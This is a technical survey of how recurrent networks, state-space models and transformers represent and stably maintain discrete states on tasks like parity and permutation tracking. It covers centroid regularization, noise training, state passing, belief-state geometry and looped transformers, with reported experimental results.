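A direct way to stop such differences from growing is to round the hidden state at every step. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth did this in 1993, after they saw the clusters in their second-order networks become unstable on long strings. Each hidden unit in their new network could take only two values, so any error too small to flip a unit disappeared at the next step. The step function that does this rounding is flat almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. During training they used the slope of a smooth sigmoid instead. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, say these networks generalize better to long sequences.

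Rounding each unit restricts the hidden states to the corners of a cube. Wang and Niepert instead gave the network k centroids s₁, …, s_k and trained their positions along with the other weights. At each step, an ordinary recurrent update first computes a vector u. The network then compares u with every centroid and replaces it with a weighted average of them:

α_i = exp(u·s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u·s_j / τ), and h = Σ_i α_i s_i.

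The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to a single centroid. At a low temperature, nearly all of it does, and in the limit of zero the network becomes a deterministic automaton, provided that h carries everything from one step to the next, as in a GRU. This doesn't hold for an LSTM, because it also carries a cell state, a second vector that bypasses the centroids.

With one hidden number and two centroids at 1 and −1, the weighted average is exactly tanh(u/τ). Setting u = ah and τ = 1/3 gives the tanh parity tracker from the beginning. The two states collapse if τ is 1 or more, so centroids don't guarantee stable states by themselves. For centroids at c and −c, the two states stay separate only if c² is greater than τ. Wang and Niepert used a temperature of 1, but with 100 units, random centroids in their starting range have a squared length of about 8.

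Wang and Niepert tested the method on the Tomita languages. With 50 centroids available, the trained GRUs used only as many as the smallest correct automaton has states, without the redundant states found in ordinary networks. The extracted automaton was correct each time. The result covers only five of the seven languages. They skipped the two that require parity and counting modulo 3 over the whole string, because a plain GRU didn't reach perfect training accuracy on them within an hour.

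Their tests on longer inputs included balanced brackets, with a nesting depth of at most 5 in training. Some of the LSTMs had peepholes, connections that let the gates read the cell state. The table gives error rates:

| Training set | Test strings | LSTM | LSTM with centroids | With centroids and peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,286 strings | depth 10–20, up to 100 symbols | 33% | 26% | 0.1% |
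| 22,286 strings | depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54% | 54% | 2% |
| 1,008 strings | depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 52% | 51% | 38% |

Centroids made little difference without peepholes. On another task, recognizing palindromes of up to 100 symbols, adding either peepholes or centroids alone reduced the error rate from 31% to about 28%, and adding both reduced it to 10.5%.

A finite set of centroids cannot count brackets nested to arbitrary depth. The successful LSTM mainly used two centroids, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and kept the count in its cell state. The experiment therefore shows that centroids can lead a network to store a count elsewhere, but it does not show how long a large set of centroids would stay distinct.

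### Noise during training

Tanh units can also learn to hold discrete values without built-in centroids. The networks in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* had 20 tanh units and the update

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b + h_{t−1} ∘ ξ_t),

where ξ_t is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each unit, and ∘ multiplies two vectors position by position.

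The noise makes intermediate values unreliable. If the total input to a unit is 0.5, noise of ±1 can move its output between −0.46 and 0.91. If the total input is 4, the same noise keeps the output between 0.995 and 0.9999. Training therefore pushes the units that matter towards −1 or 1, where tanh is nearly flat. This flatness also shrinks errors from earlier steps, so the network learns to correct them. Because the noise is proportional to the unit's previous value, a unit at 0 receives none, and a penalty on the weights can switch it off.

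After training, the hidden vectors formed very compact clusters. On the third Tomita language, which forbids an odd-length run of b's after an odd-length run of a's, only 4 of the 20 units were active, and their activations formed eight clusters. Every vector in a cluster moved to the same next cluster on a given symbol, and minimization reduced the eight clusters to the five states of the correct automaton. In base-4 addition, the activations of six units formed 14 clusters. Only one of the six units fed back into the recurrent layer, presumably to store the carry, which is the only information needed from earlier digits.

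The study also tested whether the clusters attract nearby vectors by adding Gaussian noise at levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 to vectors starting at the cluster centres. Across all starting clusters and all five-symbol inputs, the average distance from the expected centres fell almost to zero within a few steps. The noise was 5 to 20 times as large as the disturbances Chung and colleagues used, so the result is better evidence of how large an error a network can tolerate. But a few runs could have ended in the wrong cluster without raising the average much.

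The longest test ran 20 networks per problem on 100 strings of a million symbols each, at least 10,000 times the training length. The published curves cover two languages, and the networks stayed at 100% accuracy on both. An LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on the third Tomita language, and much earlier on the language of strings that start with b and end with a.

Both languages mainly test whether the network can store one bit. A random string almost always breaks the Tomita rule within its first few dozen symbols, and the correct answer is "reject" for every later symbol. The other language requires remembering the first symbol. Holding one bit for a million steps is strong evidence of stable states, but parity would also test whether the network can switch between states hundreds of thousands of times without a mistake. Parity was one of the training problems, but the published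 curves don't include it. The comparison between the LSTM and the noisy tanh network also doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because their architectures differ too.

### Starting from later hidden states

Training with noise exposes a network to hidden states close to those it already reaches. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute failures on long sequences to unfamiliar hidden states, so they trained language models to start from a variety of hidden states instead of always from zero.

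They took Mamba-2 models with 370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters and continued training for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with different starting states:

| Starting state | Effect on sequences of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of a fixed size | slight improvement in the smallest model only |
| Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of real final states | large improvement in the two smaller models |
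| final state of another sequence (state passing) | length generalization in all three |
| final state of the preceding part of the same text | length generalization in all three |

Results improved as the starting states more closely resembled real ones. With 500 steps, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens generalized to sequences of 128,000. In one small model, state passing made the hidden state larger at almost every position, but its size stayed nearly constant beyond the training length. The original problem was therefore the change in the states rather than their size.

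A model could reach low perplexity on long texts by using only recent tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested recall of older ones. They hid a five-digit number in a long text and asked for it at the end. After fine-tuning on texts of 2,048 tokens with the second kind of noise, the 780-million-parameter model answered perfectly at 256,000 tokens. On a copying task, state passing raised character accuracy from 27% to 47% at three times the longest training length.

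These results are consistent with the theorem on affine updates. Mamba-2's update is affine, so it can't correct errors between fixed references, but state passing can train the model to work with drifted states and can change the update to reduce drift. This mostly helps with the shared drift that q(t) doesn't measure. The experiments tracked perplexity and task accuracy on text, and didn't measure the effect on centroids.

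The method would need to change for parity, because a parity network's starting state already represents "even" or "odd", whereas a language model can often ignore the unrelated text behind its starting state. The correct answers would have to continue from the parity network's starting state, or training would teach the network to discard the information it has to keep.

### Deleting the added vector

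Unfamiliar states can't explain every failure. In the earlier experiment in which networks started from an exact solution, their hidden states began at fixed references, and training still made them fail on long sequences. *The Automaton Underneath* traces this to the vector that the update adds at each step. The network computes

h_t = R_n(x_t) ⋯ R_1(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

where each R is a Householder matrix, I − 2uuᵀ. It reflects the hidden state across the plane at right angles to a unit vector u, which depends on the input. The experiment compared networks trained with and without b(x_t), using 112 hidden numbers, the same data and the same amount of training. All the networks in the table had a median accuracy of 100% at position 32, the end of the training length. The accuracies below are medians of five runs at position 512. S4 consists of all rearrangements of four objects.

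| Task | Reflections per step | Trained with the vector | Trained without it | Vector removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| modulo 3 | 2 | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| S4 | 3 | 26% | 100% | 99% |
| A5 | 4 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| S5 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 99% |

The number of reflections also matters, because deleting the vector helps only if the remaining update can carry out the task. Swapping two objects takes one reflection, and moving five objects in a circle takes four. With only three reflections, networks on S5 reached about 27% at position 32, with or without the vector.

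#### How this fits the affine theorem

In the theorem's condition A_s c_g + b_s = c_g, the term b_s is the sum of the vectors added during a return sequence, each transformed by the later updates. If the reflections alone bring every reference back, b_s must be zero. Training then has to make the transformed vectors cancel over every such sequence, unless the model has no b(x_t), in which case b_s is zero from the start.

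Some added vectors are harmless, such as the one in the earlier affine update that swaps the two parity states exactly. But if the input 0 adds even a small vector, the error grows with every 0. Networks tested only on short sequences can tolerate this error.

Reflections can't correct errors, so deleting the vector only removes a source of new ones. If one of these networks were disturbed at step 20, any resulting error in the symbolic subspace should still be there at step 512. The study includes no such test.

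#### Why counting modulo 3 still drifts

Counting modulo 3 still fails because small errors in the learned angle add up. With four reflections instead of two, the median accuracy at position 512 fell to 0%, although some runs reached 100%.

A network that had lost the state would still guess correctly a third of the time, but the failed runs had an accuracy of zero. Their hidden states had probably stayed in separate groups and turned together until each group took another's place. If so, q(t) would be low while every answer was wrong.

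#### How far the result extends

In the S5 task, the network has to report the position of one chosen object, so it needs to distinguish only five states, even though the inputs can produce all 120 orderings. Chance accuracy is therefore 20%, and the experiment does not test whether 120 centroids can stay apart.

The study has one author and covers one architecture, one optimizer and tasks with only two input symbols. Its longest test is 16 times the training length, compared with 1,000 times for the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe. However, the author fixed the predictions before running the main experiments and reported that the one about where the networks stored their solution was wrong. All 202 runs took under an hour on a consumer graphics card, so other researchers could easily repeat them.

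Removing the vector after training was less reliable in larger networks. In parity networks with two or four reflections instead of one, it restored long-range accuracy in only one or two of five runs, apparently because the extra reflections had adapted to the vector. The vector isn't always harmful, since a different linear architecture mentioned in the paper tracks S5 on long sequences with an added vector.

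Ebrahimi and Memisevic's results support this more limited conclusion, since the vector harmed rotation models but not models with unrestricted matrices. They also give a reason to interpret success on parity cautiously. They froze a network's random recurrent weights, gave it no added vector, and trained only the readout on two sequences of ten symbols. The best run was perfect on sequences of 400 symbols. Multiplying by random positive and negative numbers already tracks parity through the signs, so the network had little to learn.

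### The cost of state-dependent updates

State passing and deleting the vector both leave the update affine. Rounding, learned centroids and saturated tanh units correct errors, but they make the update state-dependent. This rules out the exact parallel scan, which merges successive affine updates into one. Two tanh steps in a row have no comparable short form, so a computer has to finish each step before it starts the next.

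One alternative is to guess all the hidden states of a sequence at once and repeatedly improve the guess. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses three such methods, DEER, ELK and ParaRNN. All three use Newton's method, which replaces the nonlinear update with an affine approximation around the current guess. Because the approximation is affine, a parallel scan can solve it, and the solution becomes the next guess.

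This replaces the single exact scan with several approximate ones, and the number needed isn't known in advance. Each step also requires a matrix of slopes, which takes a lot of memory when the hidden state is large. ParaRNN saves memory by restricting the recurrent matrix to its diagonal, but hidden units then can't mix within the recurrence. Mishra and colleagues think running the steps in order might be faster.

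Their own model keeps the sequential steps but makes each one more useful. Its hidden state is a matrix H, and the update is

Z_t = tanh(H_{t−1}W + k_t v_tᵀ), H_t = f_t H_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) Z_t.

The vectors k and v and the gate f, a number between 0 and 1, depend only on the input, so they can be calculated for the whole sequence in parallel. Only the update of H has to run one step at a time. A matrix can hold more than a vector for a similar number of weights, and its multiplications run efficiently on graphics processors even when the batch of sequences is small.

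A network that learns to protect its memory by keeping the gate near 1 loses most of the error correction that tanh provides. In a one-number version with the update h ← f·h + (1 − f)·tanh(3h), where f is the gate, a gate of 0.9 shrinks a small error by about 10% per step, so the error takes about 45 steps to fall to a hundredth of its size. A gate of 1 preserves both the state and the error exactly.

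Mishra and colleagues trained models on S3 with sequences of 128 symbols. Their model and a GRU stayed at 99.5% accuracy or better on sequences of up to 512 symbols. Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to 256 and then declined, and Gated DeltaNet, a related model with one correction per input, didn't learn the task. This agrees with the gap Chung and colleagues found, though the test extends to only four times the training length.

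To limit the slowdown in language models, Mishra and colleagues replaced only one recurrent layer with the new layer in a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 13.51 to 13.07, close to the 13.00 they obtained by replacing all the recurrent layers. Training speed stayed within 6% of the original model's. A state-dependent update can therefore slow training only slightly if a model needs just one such layer. However, perplexity doesn't measure whether that layer holds discrete states, and the S3 test used much smaller networks trained only for that task.

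## Evidence from transformers

The networks described so far carry a hidden state from one step to the next, but a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, instead gives each position in the sequence its own vector. At first, this vector represents only the token (the word or symbol) at that position. In each of a fixed number of layers, attention adds information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small feedforward network called an MLP adds the result of a further calculation. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. The readout turns its final value into an answer.

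The last-layer vector at position 20 has no influence on position 21, which can read only from the lower layers of earlier positions. A researcher can still compute a centroid for each symbolic state at every position, and q(t) still indicates whether a readout could distinguish the states there. But a rising q(t) no longer means that each step passes its error to the next. The theorem on affine updates doesn't apply either, because there is no return map.

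Even the noise test that Chung and colleagues used is uninformative for transformers. Noise in the last layer at position 20 does not affect position 21 in any transformer, including one that never learned the task. Noise in a lower layer can affect later positions, but it passes only through the remaining layers, however long the sequence is.

A transformer can loop either by writing intermediate states as tokens and reading them back or by applying the same layers repeatedly. Without a loop, it has to compute the state from scratch at every position.

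### Working out the state at each position

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to report the order of a set of objects after each rearrangement, a family of tasks that includes S3. They used linear classifiers, called probes, to find which layers contain the state, and copied vectors between runs to see which affect the answer. The networks consistently learned one of two methods, neither of which simulates the sequence step by step.

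In the associative algorithm, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence. For example, given the swaps (12), (23), (12), (23), one layer combines the first two into a single shift of all three objects, and does the same with the last two. The next layer combines the two shifts, which gives the final order C A B. After l layers, the vector at a position represents the combined effect of the last 2^l inputs, so in principle 12 layers could cover 4,096 inputs.

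Until a layer covers the whole sequence, its vectors represent changes rather than states. If a researcher labelled them by the current symbolic state, the groups could overlap even in a network that answers perfectly. Errors also have fewer chances to build up, because information from 4,096 inputs passes through 12 combinations instead of 4,096 updates. In this idealized form, the number of layers, rather than drift, limits how long a sequence the network can handle.

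The parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the number of swaps is even or odd. In S3 this narrows the six possible states to three. It then works out the rest much as the associative algorithm does. The networks had trouble implementing this second part reliably, and the algorithm a network learned sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. Which one it learned was largely a matter of chance, although Li and colleagues could steer it with an intermediate training task. Their probes and interventions test what the vectors contain and affect, but don't measure how far apart the groups are.

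Pretrained language models may not keep a running state when they read ordinary sentences. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, described the contents of seven boxes, added instructions such as putting a watch into Box 1, and then asked what one of the boxes contained. Probes on the last token of the question in CodeLlama-13B predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box being asked about, compared with about 50% for guessing. But probes that predicted where each object was, regardless of which box the question was about, stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing.

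The model evidently gathers the relevant facts only once it is clear which box matters. This leaves no vector for the complete state, so researchers can't follow its centroid through the text. Tang and colleagues suspect that this shortcut works because the text names the objects outright, whereas a model that composes rearrangements has to work out the result. The shortcut is fragile because the models handle removals by suppressing the object's name everywhere instead of in one box, and the researchers found the errors this should cause.

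Larger models still have this problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty. None of the pretrained models it tested, including closed frontier models, robustly solved the third level, the lowest that includes parity and S3. The benchmark measures only performance, so it can't show whether the models failed to form separate states or formed them and then lost them.

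Transformers also differ in how their representations develop during training. Van Rossem and Saxe counted distinct vectors in a one-layer transformer while it learned modular subtraction. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell as different inputs came to share the same pattern, much like the number of hidden states in their recurrent networks. The hidden-layer vectors showed no clear merging.

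The recurrent networks' automata were finite because transitions led back to existing states. Shared attention patterns don't create such transitions. Modular subtraction also has fixed-length inputs, so the experiment can't show whether merged attention patterns help on longer sequences.

### Beliefs in place of states

In parity and S3, the input determines the state completely. When the input doesn't determine the state, as in the earlier programs with hidden changes, a network can at best keep a probability for each state. Suppose a hidden process is in state A or B and switches with probability 0.1 after each symbol. In state A it produces the symbol a 80% of the time and b otherwise, and in state B it produces b 80% of the time and a otherwise. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a, a, b should give state A a probability of 0.80 after the first symbol, 0.92 after the second,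 and 0.56 after the third.

This list of probabilities is called a belief state. When an observer with belief η sees the symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where T(x) contains the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing x, and 1 is a column of ones. The denominator rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1, which an affine recurrence can't do.

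With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. In the special case of parity, the observer is always certain, so beliefs occupy only the corners and a network can give each belief a centroid. In general, beliefs can be spread over the whole triangle. If a researcher labelled a perfect predictor's vectors by the true hidden state, the groups would overlap, because the symbols a, a, b can come from either state. A high q(t) would reflect uncertainty in the data rather than a failure of the network.

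In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found such beliefs in a trained transformer. Their data came from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. Beliefs about these states form a fractal in the triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream recovered this fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of fitting a shape to many dimensions.

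Their second process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. An optimal observer of this process has only 36 possible beliefs, so Shai and colleagues could plot the mean activation, or centroid, for each one. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network thus kept some distinctions that mattered only for later symbols. This geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers, not in the last layer alone.

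Belief updating is recursive, but attention processes all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer still approximates the beliefs on Mess3 data. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, computed as if the others hadn't occurred. These sums form a different fractal from the exact beliefs, and the MLP then turns it into something close to them.

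In one of their networks, the weight of a token fell to about 0.55 of its previous value with each step back, so a token 20 steps back had almost no influence. That suits the data, because the effect of the past on the process fades at the same rate. For the same reason, such data can't test how long a transformer keeps two states apart when the distinction never fades, as in parity.

Transformers can represent beliefs about several things at once without interference between them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Representing every combination of beliefs jointly would take 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately takes 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and each process had its own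 set of directions at right angles to the others.

The same arrangement would help keep discrete states apart. Five parity bits have 32 combined states, but if each bit has its own axis with values 1 and −1, the nearest centroids are still 2 apart.

All these networks were small and trained on artificial data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for triangles like these, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, in a large pretrained model. Only one candidate group of features was supported by both its predictions and an intervention on the model.

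### A direct test for discrete states

A few clusters could still describe a continuous belief well in practice. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on two-layer transformers trained on hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. The study first appeared in May 2026, and a later version replaced its design and main results.

Three settings used the same hidden process but differed in how much the symbols reveal about its state. In the easy setting, for example, the first state produces its most common symbol 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the hard one. Five networks were trained in each setting until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible value.

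X then ran k-means with four clusters on activations from one set of sequences, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and kept the clusters and their matches fixed. It used the moves between clusters on new sequences to estimate a table of transition probabilities. The transition error is the average KL divergence between the rows of this table and those of the true one, and it is 0 if the tables agree. A table with four equal probabilities in every row would have an error of 0.37.

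To test causation, X replaced the vector at one position with a vector from another sequence, in either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the output changed. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state identified by an optimal observer | 56% | 52% | 38% |
| Hidden state identified by the clusters | 49% | 43% | 29% |
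| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Output change, swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Output change, swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |

In the easy setting, the trained network beat the random-label comparison, but an untrained network did almost as well, so most of the structure there didn't come from learning. This is probably because the latest token reveals a lot about the state in this setting and strongly affects the residual stream even before training. Untrained recurrent networks similarly group their hidden vectors by recent inputs.

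The medium setting gives better evidence of learning, since training reduced the error in all five networks, by 0.049 on average. In the hard setting, the clusters were no better than random labels. This is weak evidence about transformers, because even an optimal observer would be only slightly more accurate than always guessing the most common state. The transition probabilities imply that the process spends about 37% of its time in that state.

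The swaps show that the clusters matter for the output, but they are weak evidence that the network uses discrete states. The vectors apparently came from the last layer, where only the readout still acts on them. Vectors in the same cluster are close together, so a linear readout tends to give them similar scores whether or not the network uses discrete states. Swapping vectors in a lower layer and checking later positions would better test whether the network uses the clusters to track the state.

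X also replaced vectors with cluster centroids and compared the output with the exact symbol probabilities for the intended state. In the easy setting, the right centroid reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong one raised it to 0.938. One would expect the remaining divergence of 0.323 if the centroid averages over beliefs of varying certainty, and so represents "probably state 2" rather than "state 2". In the hard setting, the right and wrong centroids had nearly the same effect.

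X concludes that the benchmark provides "no support for literal discrete neural states". K-means always returns four clusters when set to find four, the untrained networks explain most of the easy result, and the clusters become less useful as the symbols become less informative. A smoother representation of probabilities would fit all of this. But the experiment doesn't rule out discrete states in tasks like parity, where the input leaves no uncertainty.

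It also found no evidence that the networks had learned the beliefs. A linear probe recovered the exact beliefs well from trained networks, with an R² of 0.93 in the easy setting, but it did about as well on untrained ones. A probe given only the last four tokens matched or beat both. This doesn't contradict the results on Mess3, where the geometry became more accurate during training, but it does mean that probe results, like clusters, need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

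### Writing the state down

A transformer can also be trained to write out the state after every input before it gives its final answer, a form of chain of thought. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, using GPT-2-style models on three groups, including A5, each with 60 states. The model reads the whole list of inputs and then writes the states one at a time, so it needs only the previous written state and the next input to compute each new state.

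Most of the computation happened in the late MLPs. Of the 3,600 (60 × 60) combinations of previous state and input, 60 lead to each new state. Zhang and colleagues found neurons active mainly for the combinations that lead to one particular state. They assigned 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state on this basis, but their threshold was lenient, and only about 15% of the neurons matched a state perfectly.

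To test whether the model treats equivalent inputs alike, they compared the sets of active neurons N and N′ for two inputs:

overlap = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.

At every step examined, the overlap averaged close to 1 when both inputs led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different ones. This corresponds to a small spread within states and a large separation between them. But the measure counts shared neurons instead of distances, so it doesn't capture differences in how strongly the neurons respond.

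#### How a written token removes errors

Writing a token turns the continuous vector back into a discrete state. Suppose a parity model gives "even" a score of 5 and "odd" a score of 1, and in a second run an error changes the scores to 3.2 and 2.9. If the model always writes the token with the highest score, it writes "even" both times, and the next step looks up the same stored vector. The written token therefore carries none of the error. Rounding the hidden state of a recurrent network has the same effect.

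If the error had put "odd" ahead, the next step would have started from a clean vector for the wrong state. The model therefore fails by occasionally jumping to a wrong state instead of drifting gradually. If a model writes the wrong state once in 10,000 steps, about 90% of its runs will have no mistakes after 1,000 steps.

The models relied heavily on the latest written state. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a false one, accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7%, while false states earlier in the list made almost no difference. Training on examples with this kind of mistake raised accuracy to 89.6%. Further tests indicated that the retrained model recovered the correct state by attending to its own internal vectors from the previous step. A transformer can therefore carry continuous information past a written token, along with any errors in that information.

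When the training data left out some of the written states, the models also learned to compute two or three transitions in successive layers before writing the next state. Between written states, they again depended on continuous vectors.

#### Why written states don't guarantee length

Removing drift didn't make the models work on sequences longer than those they were trained on. A model trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs wrote the whole list of states correctly 99% of the time at length 20, 87% at length 22, 53% at 23, 9% at 25 and 0% at 30. An LSTM trained on the same lengths made no errors up to length 30.

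A constant error rate can't explain such a fall. At a constant rate, a model that completes 20 steps correctly 99% of the time would complete 25 steps about 98.7% of the time. Something must change when the sequence exceeds the training length. Each step requires attention to find the next input in the list, and attention may select the wrong input at unfamiliar positions.

Of the transformer studies described here, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest to following the groups as the context grows. They trained a model on sequences of length 10 to 20 and tracked, at each step of longer sequences, what share of the active neurons belonged to the correct state. The share dropped sharply at steps beyond those seen in training. On slightly longer sequences it rose again in the last few steps, so they suggested that activating the right neurons may not be what limits the length the model can handle.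 They didn't measure centroids, so it is unclear whether the groups moved, widened or merged.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers again and again, with the update

H_k = F(H_{k−1} + E(x)), starting from H_0 = 0.

H contains the vectors at all positions, and E(x) represents the whole input. The network adds E(x) again on every pass, so it receives all the inputs each time, whereas a recurrent network receives one per step. But H carries information from pass to pass, so errors can still accumulate. F is nonlinear, so the theorem on affine updates doesn't rule out error correction.

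In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps, using as many passes as swaps. The training data gave only the final arrangement. The table shows how often the networks got all five balls right on longer sequences, averaged over three seeds.

| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
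| Looped, 1 layer, width 128 | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped, 4 layers, width 256 | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 7 layers, width 128 | 28.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1% | 0% |

The seven-layer network used about as much computation in training as the smallest looped one, so the looped networks' advantage came from reusing layers. That advantage had disappeared by 40 to 80 swaps, when the best looped network placed 22% of individual balls correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

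Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the input. The networks in the table received each swap as a single token, with no explicit information about its position. Adding standard position codes to the smallest looped network cut its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18%. With the same position codes and each swap written as a sentence, accuracy fell to 0.3%, even though the network had learned the training lengths perfectly. As with written states, much of the difficulty seems to come from reading inputs at unfamiliar positions.

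Jung and colleagues also varied the number of passes after training, in a single network with two layers. On 20 to 40 swaps, 25% more passes raised accuracy from 20% to 29.4%, and tripling the passes gave 24.4%. On 11 to 19 swaps, tripling the passes lowered accuracy only from 98.6% to 97.4%.

With three times as many passes for 11 to 19 swaps, the network ran for 33 to 57 passes and kept nearly all its answers. That is more passes than it normally used for 20 to 40 swaps, where it usually failed. Running the loop for longer therefore did little damage by itself, and the larger number of swaps was probably the main problem.

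The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show what happened inside the loop. A researcher could find out by grouping the vectors for each ball's owner by the correct colour and computing the centroids after every pass. If the groups form and then widen, the loop is accumulating errors. If they never form on long sequences, the network is failing to combine the swaps.
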